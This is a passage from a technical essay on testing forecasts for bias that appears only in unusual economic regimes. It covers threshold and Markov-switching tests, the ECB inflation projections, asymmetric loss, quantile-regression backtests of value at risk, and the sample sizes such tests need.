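The usual critical values are wrong here because the threshold γ drops out of the equation under the null hypothesis, θ = 0. Every value of γ then fits equally well, and the estimate lands wherever chance has made the errors look most different. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so their combined false alarm rate is lower than this, but the largest of their Wald statistics still exceeds 5.99, the usual critical value, more than 5% of the time.

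The corrected test works as follows:

1. The evaluator lists candidate thresholds, typically from the 15th to the 85th percentile of S.
2. For each candidate, the evaluator runs the regression and computes the Wald statistic for μ = θ = 0.
3. The evaluator reduces these statistics to one number. Odendahl and colleagues consider the largest value, the plain average and an average that gives more weight to large values.
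4. To find the critical value, a computer multiplies each case's contribution to the regression by a random number with mean zero, recomputes the statistics at every candidate threshold and reduces them in the same way. It repeats this many times, and the value that 5% of the simulated results exceed becomes the critical value.

The random numbers remove any systematic bias from the simulated data. Each case keeps the same random number at every threshold, so the simulation reproduces the overlap between neighbouring tests and thereby accounts for the search across thresholds. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the procedure also spreads each random number over adjacent cases to imitate correlation between errors.

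The same method works for loss differences. Odendahl and colleagues used it on forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe assets, from 1966 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates forecast no better than a historical average, but it did better when economic growth was low. Tests of average performance had missed this advantage, and in simulations they also missed advantages that switched with the state.

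The limits on γ matter for anyone interested in rare conditions. They keep at least 15% of cases on each side, so that neither bias estimate depends on a handful of observations. But the turmoil in the example covers only the top 10% of cases, and its true boundary is outside the search. At the 85th percentile, the nearest candidate, the upper group contains the ten turmoil forecasts and five ordinary ones. Its mean error is

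(10 × (−0.9) + 5 × 0.1) / 15 = −0.57,

so more than a third of the bias has disappeared. An evaluator can widen the search, at the price of relying on fewer cases at the edge.

### Regimes that nobody observes

Unlike a threshold test, a *Markov-switching* model doesn't need an observable state variable. It assumes that the forecaster moves between hidden regimes, each with its own bias, and that the chance of leaving the current regime is the same in every period. The evaluator infers the regimes from the errors. A long run of negative errors, for example, suggests a regime in which forecasts are too high.

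Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Markov Switching Rationality*, developed tests of this type and applied them to the Blue Chip survey's professional forecasts of the US federal funds rate, the main interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. The forecasts were systematically too high when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates and unbiased otherwise. Forecasts derived from market prices had a similar bias. Forecasts of economic growth and inflation did not, so the problem seems specific to monetary policy rather than a general failure in downturns.

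It is less clear that the forecasters could have done better. If they did not know that a series of cuts had begun, their errors may reflect surprise. But if easing periods last long enough for forecasters to recognise them, the later errors become predictable, and a rational forecaster would have corrected them. Regressing the errors on something the forecasters could see, such as whether the Federal Reserve had cut rates at its last meeting, would help to distinguish surprise from errors they could have corrected.

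Markov-switching tests are also more fragile than threshold tests. As with γ, the switching probabilities have no meaning when there is only one regime, and a further mathematical irregularity rules out the correction described above. In their earlier paper, Odendahl and colleagues add that the available tests depend on assuming the right distribution for the data. If the errors come from a single regime but large ones are more common than under a normal distribution, a mixture of two normal regimes may fit them better than one does, and the test then detects switching that never happened. This is a serious drawback for evaluators studying unusual conditions, where large errors are expected.

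### The European Central Bank's inflation projections

*The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2025) is the most detailed application of the threshold test to bias, and its 2024 working paper version gives the full results. The paper studies the European Central Bank's (ECB) quarterly projections of euro-area inflation from 1999 to 2023, from the current quarter to eight quarters ahead. The state variable is the inflation rate the bank could see when it made the projection, which the paper approximates by averaging the previous quarter's rate and the rate in the first month of the current quarter.

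The table shows the estimated bias in percentage points. The threshold was 1.8% at each of these horizons, and the last column gives the level at which the difference between the two states was statistically significant.

| Quarters ahead | All cases | Inflation below 1.8% | Inflation at or above 1.8% | Significance of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.21 | 5% |
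| 3 | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.29 | 10% |
| 4 | +0.17 | −0.09 | +0.37 | 10% |

None of the averages in the second column differs significantly from zero. But when Granziera and colleagues pooled the horizons from zero to five quarters, the average bias was +0.10 points, significant at the 5% level. Pooling provides more observations, but forecasts of the same quarter made at different times tend to miss in the same direction, so the extra observations add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

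When inflation was at or above 1.8%, the ECB's projections were too low, by 0.10 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. That threshold is close to other researchers' estimates of the ECB's actual target when its official aim was "below, but close to, 2%". The ECB apparently assumed that inflation would return to target faster than it did.

Granziera and colleagues found that errors in the ECB's assumptions about oil prices, interest rates and exchange rates did not explain the bias in its inflation forecasts. Simple statistical models tended to err the other way, predicting too much inflation when it was high. But a constant forecast of 1.8% would have had a bias similar in sign and size to the ECB's. The researchers suggest that the bank may have used its projections to steer public expectations towards the target, but they do not claim to have shown this.

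The statistical evidence at single horizons is modest. At four quarters, the estimated difference between the states is 0.46 points with a standard error of 0.26. The ratio of the two, 1.8, would just reach significance at the 10% level if the threshold had been known in advance, but searching for a threshold normally calls for stronger evidence. The pooled estimates are clearer, subject to the reservation already given. The Korean results also help, because Seong and Lee found the same lean towards the target using a published threshold instead of searching for one.

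Granziera and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the state defined by inflation in the quarter being forecast. At the four-quarter horizon, the bias above the threshold rose from 0.37 to 0.75 points. The forecaster's dilemma would produce such an increase, because selecting quarters in which inflation turned out high favours those in which it exceeded the forecast. A user of the projections could have acted only on the smaller figure, since inflation in the target quarter was not yet known.

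The "high" state is the more common of the two, covering 58% of the observations, so the study is not evidence that the ECB fails in extreme conditions. The authors also excluded the largest errors, which fell in the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, to show that crises were not driving the result. The cut-off was 1 point for forecasts one or two quarters ahead, 1.5 points for three to five and 1.75 points for six to eight. The authors describe their findings as applying to "normal" times.

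Excluding large errors can make an unbiased forecaster look biased. If a forecaster makes 95 errors of +0.1 and 5 of −1.9, the mean error is zero, but without the five large errors it is +0.1. This may have affected the ECB estimates, depending on the signs of the excluded errors. An evaluator worried about crises could exclude crisis periods using a criterion known at forecast time, or report the results with and without the exclusion.

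The results also change when the threshold moves slightly. At 1.7% or 1.75% they are about the same as at 1.8%. At 1.85% and 1.9%, the difference between the states is no longer significant at any horizon, and the four-quarter difference falls from 0.46 points to 0.17 and 0.07, respectively. Granziera and colleagues take this as a reason to estimate the threshold instead of choosing one. Much of the difference between the states therefore comes from a fairly small group of quarters with inflation just above 1.8%.

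The bias in the ECB's projections shrinks as the definition of high inflation becomes stricter. Four quarters ahead, it is 0.37 points for inflation above 1.8%, 0.26 above 1.85% and 0.21 above 1.9%. If the bias were concentrated in extreme conditions, it would grow as the threshold rose. The study is therefore evidence of a bias that depends on the state of the economy, but it doesn't show how the projections perform in the tails.

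### Could the bias be rational?

All of these tests assume that a rational forecaster aims for an average error of zero. That is the right aim if overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally harmful. But a finance ministry that budgets around economic growth forecasts may deliberately bias them slightly low, because an unexpected deficit does more harm than an unexpected surplus.

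Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, consider a forecaster whose loss is αe² when the error is positive and (1 − α)e² when it is negative. (This α measures asymmetry and is not the intercept of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.) At α = 0.5 the loss is symmetric. At α = 0.4, a forecast that is too high produces 1.5 times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount.

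Such a forecaster lowers the forecast until a further reduction would cost as much as it saves. Write e⁺ for the size of a positive error and e⁻ for the size of a negative one, each counted as zero when the error has the other sign. At the best forecast,

α E[e⁺] = (1 − α) E[e⁻],

with both expectations taken given what the forecaster knows. The mean error is E[e⁺] − E[e⁻], and the mean absolute error is E[e⁺] + E[e⁻], so

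E[e] = (1 − 2α) E[|e|].

With α = 0.4, the rational bias is a fifth of the mean absolute error.

Asymmetric loss can account for much apparent irrationality. Elliott and colleagues examined 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each predicted growth in the cash value of national output for at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 had predicted too little growth on average, and 29 failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test at the 5% level. A second test estimated each forecaster's asymmetry parameter, α, and checked whether a single value could explain the errors in relation to several known variables. With two typical sets of variables, seven and five of the 108 failed, about as many as chance would produce. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the asymmetry did not have to be extreme. Elliott and colleagues caution that with so few forecasts per person, the test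 could easily miss real irrationality.

Naghi (2014), in *A Forecast Rationality Test that Allows for Loss Function Asymmetries*, offers evaluators a way round the objection. Asymmetric costs, Naghi argues, shift a forecaster's errors up or down on average but do not make them predictable. The null hypothesis should therefore be

E[e | information at forecast time] = E[e],

which allows any constant bias. In the regime regression this amounts to testing θ = 0 and leaving μ free. Naghi's own test is broader. It subtracts the mean error from every error, multiplies the results by a whole family of nonlinear functions of known variables, and takes the largest average in absolute size. Resampling blocks of the data provides the critical values. The evaluator does not need to know the forecaster's costs or assume a formula for them.

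The argument holds if the spread of possible errors is the same in all conditions, but fails if volatility varies. In the formula above, the rational bias is proportional to the mean absolute error *given what the forecaster knows*. Suppose a forecaster with α = 0.4 has a mean absolute error of 0.5 points in calm conditions and 2 points in turmoil. The rational bias is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points in calm conditions and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points in turmoil. The forecaster has used all the available information, yet the errors are predictable from the state, and with enough data Naghi's test would reject rationality. Turmoil is more or less defined by high volatility, so this problem is common when testing for hidden bias.

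Elliott and colleagues had already shown that, in general, asymmetric loss shifts the coefficients in a regression of errors on known variables by (1 − 2α) times the coefficients in a regression of *absolute* errors on the same variables. They recommend reporting the second regression alongside the first. In the example, the mean absolute error rises by 1.5 points in turmoil, so asymmetric loss alone produces θ = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If absolute errors do not vary with the state, Naghi's reply holds.

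Naghi's results for the US survey show how hard these tests can be to interpret. For the median forecast of the price level, Naghi's test rejected rationality at the 10% level with all six sets of variables, while the test of Elliott and colleagues did so with none. Naghi attributes the difference to a nonlinear relation between errors and known information. Changing volatility could also produce such a relation, but its contribution was probably small because the estimated α was about 0.56, not significantly different from 0.5.

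Granziera and colleagues reject an asymmetric loss function as an explanation for the ECB's bias because a central bank that fears high inflation more than low inflation should overpredict inflation, whereas the ECB underpredicted it. They also argue that asymmetric loss does not produce a bias that varies with the state, but it does if volatility varies with the state. The size of the effect is a better argument. With a mild asymmetry (α = 0.4), a 0.46-point difference in bias between the states would require mean absolute errors to differ by about 2.3 points, and the study had excluded all errors above 1.5 points at that horizon. A mild asymmetry therefore cannot explain the estimate, although the true difference may be well below 0.46.

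With a fixed α, the factor (1 − 2α) has the same sign in every state, so changing volatility can enlarge or shrink a rational bias but cannot reverse it. The Bank of Korea's three-quarter forecasts were significantly too high when inflation was below target and significantly too low when it was above. A fixed asymmetry cannot produce that reversal, though one that varies with the state of the economy might. For the ECB, the bias below the threshold was negative but not significant, and moving the threshold to 1.85% made it positive, so the evidence of a reversal is weaker there.

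If the evaluator knows the forecaster's costs, there is no need to argue from signs. An evaluator who announces in advance that squared errors will determine the score has set α = 0.5, and a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to shade the forecasts. For any other known α, Elliott and colleagues replace each error by

e − (1 − 2α)|e|

and run the same regressions as before. For the forecaster in the example, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0 in calm conditions and 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0 in turmoil, so the forecaster passes. A user whose own costs are symmetric would still want to subtract the 0.4 points of deliberate caution by raising the forecast.

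## What does quantile regression add, and what can it not show?

The tests described so far are unsuitable for quantile forecasts because they check whether forecast errors average zero. A correct 90% quantile forecast lies above the outcome nine times in ten, so its errors are mostly negative and these tests would wrongly reject it. Most tests for quantile forecasts come from banking, where regulators have to check banks' forecasts of their own trading losses.

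### Pinball loss and quantile regression

A forecaster who wants a low squared error should report the mean. The equivalent loss for a quantile is the *pinball loss*, also called check, tick or lin-lin loss. For a quantile at level τ and a forecast error e, it is

ρ(e) = e × (τ − 1{e < 0}),

where 1{e < 0} is 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 90% quantile forecast for inflation is 4%. If inflation turns out to be 6%, the loss is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If it is 2%, the loss is −2 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.2. A miss of the same size costs nine times as much when the forecast is too low.

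Because of this asymmetry, reporting the 90% quantile minimizes the expected loss. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and increases it by 0.1 per unit when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above the forecast, which means the forecast is the 90% quantile.

Pinball loss is one of a family of losses with this property. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, describe the family, whose members apply a non-decreasing function to both the forecast and the outcome before computing pinball loss. The ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on which member the evaluator picks, so a narrow win on pinball loss is weak evidence that one forecaster is better. Yen and Yen propose a test of whether one forecaster does at least as well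 as another under every loss in the family.

Ordinary regression finds the line with the smallest total squared error, which estimates the mean outcome for each value of the explanatory variable. *Quantile regression* finds the line with the smallest total pinball loss, which estimates a chosen quantile of the outcome. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) traces the method to Koenker and Bassett (1978) and notes that its central special case is the median, where the loss is proportional to the absolute error. Lines fitted at different quantile levels can have different slopes. If high inflation makes future inflation more uncertain without changing its expected value, the 90% line rises with current inflation, the 10% line falls, and the ordinary regression line is flat.

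### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression for quantiles

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression carries over directly. The evaluator runs a quantile regression of outcomes y on quantile forecasts f, at the level the forecaster was aiming for:

90% quantile of y given f = α + βf.

If the 90th-percentile forecasts are correct, then among all cases with a forecast of 4%, 90% of outcomes are at or below 4%, and the same holds for every other forecast value. The quantile regression line therefore has intercept α = 0 and slope β = 1.

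Suppose a forecaster's 90% quantile for inflation is 2% in some quarters and 6% in others. When it is 2%, 90% of outcomes actually fall below 3%, and when it is 6%, 90% fall below 5%. A quantile regression of outcomes on the forecast quantile f, fitted at the 90% level, gives the line 2 + 0.5f. The forecast quantile is one percentage point too low when it is 2% and one point too high when it is 6%, but these errors may offset each other in the overall share of outcomes that fall below it.

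The regression checks for *autocalibration*, meaning that the forecast equals the relevant quantile of the outcome given the forecast itself. A straight-line regression checks this only partially, because a forecaster whose bound is too low at both ends of its range and too high in the middle may still produce an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1.

### Testing the breaches

A bank's *value at risk* (VaR) at the 1% level is the loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. In terms of returns, it is the 1% quantile. A *breach* is an outcome beyond the forecast quantile, here a return below it. The simplest tests use only the record of breaches. Kupiec's (1995) test compares the number of breaches with the number expected. Christoffersen's (1998) test also checks whether a breach on one day makes a breach on the next more likely.

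*CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 2004) shows how a useless forecast can pass tests of both how often breaches occur and whether they cluster. Suppose a forecaster rolls a twenty-sided die each morning. On a 1, the forecaster sets the 5% quantile so high that the return is certain to fall below it, which counts as a breach. On any other roll, the forecaster sets it so low that a breach is impossible. Breaches then occur on 5% of days and do not cluster, but anyone who sees the forecast knows for certain whether there will be a breach.

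Engle and Manganelli therefore test whether anything known in advance predicts the breaches. For a quantile with an expected breach rate p, they define

Hit = 1 − p if there is a breach, and −p if there is not.

If a quantile forecast is correct, the expected value of Hit is zero given everything known at forecast time. The tests of mean forecasts use the same condition, with the forecast error in place of Hit. The *dynamic quantile (DQ) test* regresses Hit on variables known at forecast time and rejects the forecasts if those variables explain too much. It uses chi-square critical values, as before. The evaluator needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the model that produced the forecasts.

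An example shows why the choice of variables matters. A forecaster's errors have a mean of zero and follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in stress. Stress occurs 5% of the time. The forecaster also states a fixed upper bound for the error, meant as a 90% quantile, and sets it at 1.35. In calm periods about 9% of errors exceed the bound, and in stress about 33% do. Over all cases the rate is

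0.95 × 0.0885 + 0.05 × 0.326 ≈ 0.10,

as it should be. In a typical record of 1,000 cases, 84 breaches fall in the 950 calm cases and 16 in the 50 stress cases. A test of the total finds exactly the 100 breaches it expects. A DQ test with the forecast as an explanatory variable finds nothing either, since the bound never changes.

If the evaluator uses indicators for calm and stress, the DQ statistic becomes a sum over the two groups, each contributing (breaches − expected breaches)² / (cases × 0.1 × 0.9):

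(84 − 95)² / 85.5 + (16 − 5)² / 4.5 = 1.4 + 26.9 = 28.3.

This is far above 5.99, the 5% critical value for two variables, and nearly all of it comes from the 50 stress cases.

Evaluators often use past breaches as a substitute for a state variable, because lasting stress should make breaches cluster. In the example, however, most breaches occur in calm periods, so a breach is weak evidence about the current state. Even if tomorrow's state were almost always the same as today's, the chance of a breach tomorrow would be about 13% after a breach today and 10% otherwise. Engle and Manganelli suggest adding other variables that might be informative, such as a recent standard deviation or a volatility forecast.

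Engle and Manganelli applied the test to daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 share index, using 2,892 days to estimate four models and the next 500 to test them. The explanatory variables were a constant, the forecast and the last four values of Hit. One model raises its risk estimate after each breach and otherwise lowers it slowly. Its 1% forecasts for the S&P 500 had six breaches where five were expected, yet the DQ test rejected them with a p-value of 0.0035. They conclude that counting breaches alone can be a very unsatisfactory way to evaluate a VaR model.

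With so few breaches, that p-value is less reliable than it looks. In a record with five breaches in 500 days, two breaches within four days of each other add about 18 to the statistic, which is more than the 5% critical value of 12.6. A correct forecaster would produce at least one such pair by chance in about 18% of records.

The results at the 5% level are based on more breaches. At that level, the other three models all failed for the S&P 500, with p-values below 0.001, although they had breaches on only 5.6% to 6.4% of days. Engle and Manganelli think a burst of volatility that roughly coincided with the test period probably caused the failures.

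### Using the size of the miss

Hit records whether a return crossed the bound but not by how much. Gaglianone, Lima and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk models via Quantile Regression*, argue that this discards too much information. They estimate the quantile Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of returns on VaR forecasts and use a Wald statistic to test whether the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. To calculate how uncertain these estimates are, the evaluator has to estimate how densely returns lie around the quantile. Where returns are sparse, the fitted line could move a long way without changing the total loss much, so its position is uncertain.

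Their simulation generates returns whose volatility changes from day to day. The flawed forecaster uses *historical simulation*, which takes the quantile of the past year's returns as tomorrow's forecast. This method reacts slowly to rising volatility, but Gaglianone and colleagues cite a survey in which almost three quarters of the banks that disclosed their method used it. The table shows how often each test rejected a correct forecaster and this flawed one over 1,000 days, about four years of trading. The DQ test here used only a constant and the forecast.

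| Test | Correct, 1% VaR | Flawed, 1% VaR | Correct, 5% VaR | Flawed, 5% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches (Kupiec) | 4.6% | 18.9% | 4.5% | 26.7% |
| Number and clustering (Christoffersen) | 5.7% | 21.6% | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| DQ | 6.3% | 40.2% | 5.9% | 45.4% |
| Quantile regression | 7.6% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 64.4% |

The quantile regression test detects the flaw most often. This comparison uses critical values adjusted so that each test rejects correct forecasts exactly 5% of the time, so the advantage does not come from a higher false alarm rate. With the usual critical values, however, the test raises extra false alarms. It rejected correct 1% forecasts 12.5% of the time when there were only 250 days of data.

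Gaglianone and colleagues then tested two models on 1,000 daily S&P 500 returns from October 2003 to October 2007. The first was historical simulation, whose 1% forecasts were breached on 1.6% of days and whose 5% forecasts were breached on 5.5%. At the 5% significance level, neither breach-counting test rejected it, but the DQ and quantile regression tests both did. The second was a GARCH model, which predicts tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility and the latest return. It passed every test based on breaches, but the quantile regression test gave p-values of 0.010 for the 1% forecasts and 0.042 for the 5% forecasts. They count the 0.010 result as a pass, although it is a rejection at the 5% significance level they use elsewhere. Because the test rejects slightly too often in samples of this size, neither result is strong evidence against the model.

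The paper also offers a way to find the days on which a bank is exposed. The evaluator fits the regression at many quantile levels and, for each day, looks for the level at which the fitted line equals that day's VaR. That level is an estimate of the chance of a breach on that day. If it is 3% for a VaR meant to have a 1% chance, the bank has understated its risk. (The working paper calls such a forecast conservative, but that contradicts its own definition of the level.)

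This procedure distinguishes days only by their VaR forecasts. Two days with the same forecast get the same estimated chance of a breach, even if one is calm and the other falls in a crisis. The procedure can therefore show that low VaR forecasts are unreliable, but it cannot detect a regime that the forecasts do not reflect.

### Several quantiles and horizons at once

Banks and central banks often publish forecasts of several quantiles at several horizons. Three quantiles at ten horizons make 30 combinations, and testing each one separately would multiply the false alarms, as trying many thresholds does.

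Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, replace them with a joint test. Their null hypothesis is autocalibration everywhere, so that

α = 0 and β = 1 at every quantile level and every horizon.

The test statistic is the sum of the squared distances between the coefficients in all the quantile Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions and their values under the null hypothesis, multiplied by the number of periods. Its critical value comes from artificial records, built by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real record. Each period keeps its outcome together with all the forecasts of it, which preserves the links between horizons and quantiles. Drawing in blocks preserves most of the correlation over time. For each artificial record, the test measures how far the coefficients move from the original estimates. The 5% critical value is the level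 that 5% of these results exceed.

An *augmented* version adds state variables Z known at forecast time:

quantile of y given f and Z = α + βf + γZ.

The null hypothesis now also requires γ = 0. If a forecaster passes the basic test but fails the augmented one, its bounds are right on average for each forecast value but ignore useful information in Z. The augmented test is the one to use for a suspected regime, with Z as an indicator of that regime or a measure of stress. The evaluator has to choose Z in advance, as in the tests of mean forecasts.

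For financial returns, Fosten and colleagues tested a GARCH model's forecasts of the S&P 500 at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles, from one to ten trading days ahead. The test covered 2,625 days up to June 2022 and rejected autocalibration with a p-value of 0.022. All 30 intercepts were negative and all 30 slopes were below 1. With an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.8, for example, a forecast quantile of −1% should have been −1.3%, and a forecast of −5% should have been −4.5%. The model underestimated risk when it forecast low risk and overestimated it when it forecast high risk. Leaving out the COVID-19 period did not substantively change the results.

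Fosten and colleagues describe this as underestimating risk in calm times and overestimating it in volatile ones. That description is reasonable because a GARCH forecast is a measure of volatility, so the regression on forecasts is also a rough test of whether bias differs between calm and volatile periods. But noise in the model's volatility estimates could produce the same pattern. The most extreme forecasts tend to be those that noise has made more extreme, so they would be too extreme on average in any market conditions. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by adding a measure of volatility from outside the model, such as one derived from option prices.

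Longer horizons and more extreme quantiles contributed most to the test statistic. The 1% quantile accounted for 43% of it and the 5% quantile for 24%. Fosten and colleagues read this as stronger evidence of miscalibration at those horizons and quantiles. However, the statistic does not divide each deviation by its standard error, so noisier estimates contribute more even when the forecasts are correct, and estimates at the 1% quantile are usually the noisiest.

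The macroeconomic application covers four monthly US series: consumer prices, a consumption price index excluding food and energy, industrial production and employment. The forecasts came from quantile regressions on each series' latest value and an index of financial conditions. The test used 216 months from 2002 to 2019, horizons from one to twelve months, and the 10%, 25% and 50% quantiles. The p-value for all four series together was 0.067, weak evidence against autocalibration. The augmented version added the other three series as state variables.

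| Series | p-value, autocalibration | p-value, augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Consumption prices without food and energy | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Industrial production | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| Employment | 0.308 | 0.350 |

The price forecasts did worse than those for production and employment. The production and employment forecasts passed, but this is weak evidence that they are unbiased in unusual conditions, because the period contains only one US recession and none of the added variables was an indicator of recession or financial stress.

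The theory behind the joint test also assumes that the forecasting model was estimated on far more data than the evaluator uses to test it. In both applications the two samples were about the same size, so errors in estimating the model may have affected the p-values. The assumption is unnecessary when the evaluator tests only the forecasts themselves, not the model behind them, as with survey forecasts or an institution's published forecasts.

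### A high quantile is not an unusual regime

A quantile level describes a position within the distribution of possible outcomes, and every regime has its own distribution with its own 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Looking at the 90% or 99% quantile therefore doesn't by itself show how a forecaster does in unusual conditions. In the example with the fixed bound, 84 of the 100 breaches happen in calm periods, so an evaluator who examined only the breaches would mostly be studying calm periods. They would also miss the two thirds of outcomes in stress that are below the bound.

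Quantile regression can also find a stress effect in the errors of a mean forecast that has no bias. The mean forecast in the example is unbiased in both states, so an ordinary regression of its errors on a stress indicator gives an intercept and a stress effect of 0, apart from chance. A quantile regression at the 90% level gives an intercept of 1.28 and a stress effect of 2.56, because the 90% quantile of the error is 1.28 in calm periods and 3.84, three times as large, in stress. With enough data the effect would be highly significant, but it comes entirely from the wider spread of errors in stress.

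The table compares this forecaster with one that has the same spread of errors but forecasts 0.9 too high on average in stress. The stress effect is the difference between the stress and calm quantiles.

| Quantile of the error | Calm | Stress, unbiased | Stress effect | Stress, bias of −0.9 | Stress effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −3.84 | −2.56 | −4.74 | −3.46 |
| 25% | −0.67 | −2.02 | −1.35 | −2.92 | −2.25 |
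| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 75% | +0.67 | +2.02 | +1.35 | +1.12 | +0.45 |
| 90% | +1.28 | +3.84 | +2.56 | +2.94 | +1.66 |

A bias moves all the quantiles in the same direction, while a wider spread moves them apart. When both are present, a single quantile can suggest a bias in the wrong direction. For example, the biased forecaster's forecasts are too high in stress, but the stress effect at the 90% level is +1.66, which on its own might suggest that they are too low.

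The difference between the two mean errors equals the average of the stress effects over all quantile levels. In the unbiased case the positive and negative effects cancel, and in the biased case they average −0.9. An ordinary regression gives this average directly.

The median error can safely substitute for the mean error only when errors are symmetric. Suppose inflation has an 80% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 6%. The correct mean forecast is 3.6%, so the expected error (outcome minus forecast) is zero, but the median error is −0.6 percentage points. If outcomes are more skewed in stress than in calm periods, a median regression can show a stress effect even when the mean forecast is unbiased.

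Whether the spread counts against a forecaster depends on what the forecaster claimed. In the unbiased case, a forecaster who reports only a mean has made no mistake, having claimed nothing about spread. Also reporting 1.35 as the 90% quantile in every state would be a mistake, because the correct quantile is 1.28 in calm periods and 3.84 in stress. Quantile tests therefore suit forecasts of quantiles, and ordinary regressions of errors suit forecasts of means.

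Neither kind of test can locate a regime without a state variable. The fixed bound is autocalibrated, since it takes only one value and outcomes exceed that value 10% of the time. Its average pinball loss is 0.206, against 0.193 for a forecaster who uses the correct bound in each state. The fixed bound's loss is therefore 7% higher overall, but 0.2% higher in calm periods and 47% higher in stress. Testing a more extreme quantile would not solve the problem, because a fixed 99% bound can also have the right breach rate overall and the wrong one in each state. The evaluator would also have fewer breaches to work with.

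### Inferring a forecaster's costs

An economist may issue a single number without saying whether it is a mean or some other quantity. As the discussion of asymmetric loss showed, a forecaster who finds one kind of error more costly may lean the other way on purpose. If costs are proportional to the size of the error, the best forecast is a quantile. With a cost of a per unit of underprediction and b per unit of overprediction, its level is

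τ = a / (a + b),

by the same balancing argument that applies to pinball loss. A forecaster for whom underprediction costs four times as much should report the 80% quantile.

Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, work backwards from the forecasts to the cost ratios that would make them rational. They estimate the quantile Mincer–Zarnowitz regression at a series of levels and find those at which the test does not reject α = 0 and β = 1. Each of these levels corresponds to a cost ratio. In simulations where they knew the true level, the test rejected the true level less often than other levels in most cases. The number of forecasts available for the test mattered more than the amount of data used to make the forecasts.

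Guler and colleagues applied quantile regression to the growth forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared between 1969 and 2000. The ordinary Mincer–Zarnowitz regression rejected rationality. The quantile version did not reject it at levels of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which imply that overpredicting growth was between 1.22 and 2.33 times as bad as underpredicting it. Guler and colleagues summarise this as a ratio of roughly 1.5. They suggest that overpredicting was worse because it could lead to overly tight monetary policy at the wrong time.

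Guler and colleagues also studied a computer-parts manufacturer's forecasts of its shipments, one to twelve months ahead. The typical quantile level was about 0.8, so the company behaved as if a forecast that was too low cost four times as much as one that was too high. This fits a business that fears losing customers more than holding extra stock. The analysis left out months with no shipments, even when the company had forecast some. If the company really shipped nothing in those months, it overpredicted more often than the analysis shows, and the true ratio may be higher than four.

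The inferred ratio describes the forecaster's losses only if the forecaster is rational. Someone who adds 0.25 to every mean forecast out of habit will forecast above about 60% of outcomes in the example's calm periods. The method would then imply that this person loses 1.5 times as much from underprediction as from overprediction.

A state variable can help to distinguish a forecaster who adds a fixed margin out of habit from one who really has that cost ratio. The forecaster with the cost ratio reports the 60% quantile in every state, adding 0.25 in calm periods and 0.76 in stress, so its forecasts are above 60% of outcomes in both. The habitual forecaster still adds 0.25 in stress, where its forecasts are above only 53% of outcomes. In an ordinary regression of errors, the forecaster with the cost ratio would look biased in stress because its deliberate margin grows with volatility, but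 a DQ test at the 60% level would show no fault. This comparison assumes that the cost ratio is the same in calm and stress, which an evaluator would have to establish from something other than the forecasts.

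## How many unusual cases does a test need?

All of these tests can miss a real bias if the record contains too few unusual cases, but an evaluator can work out in advance how many are enough. Evaluators usually choose a size of 5% and a power of 80%.

### Biased means

Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors within the regime, and let δ be the bias in units of σ. The mean of n independent errors has a standard error of σ/√n. The ratio of the mean to its standard error therefore varies around

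δσ / (σ/√n) = δ√n

with a standard deviation of 1. The test rejects when this ratio exceeds 1.96 in size. For that to happen 80% of the time, δ√n must be 0.84 above the cut-off, so δ√n = 2.80 and

n = 7.84 / δ².

A bias of half a standard deviation takes 32 unusual cases to detect. If unusual conditions cover 5% of cases, the evaluator has to collect about 630 forecasts to get them.

A test on the overall average needs far more forecasts. If the bias is 0.5 standard deviations in the 5% of cases that are unusual and zero elsewhere, the average bias is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, which takes about 12,500 forecasts to detect. If an opposite bias in ordinary conditions cancels the one in unusual conditions, the average bias is zero and the test can't detect either one, however many forecasts it uses.

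| Bias in the regime (δ) | Unusual cases needed | Forecasts needed, testing the regime (5% of cases) | Forecasts needed, testing the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 160 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 630 | 12,500 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 15,700 | 314,000 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula of the same form for comparing two LLMs on a benchmark. In its example, detecting a three-percentage-point difference takes 969 independent questions. If the difference mattered only in a regime covering 5% of questions, the benchmark would need about 19,400.

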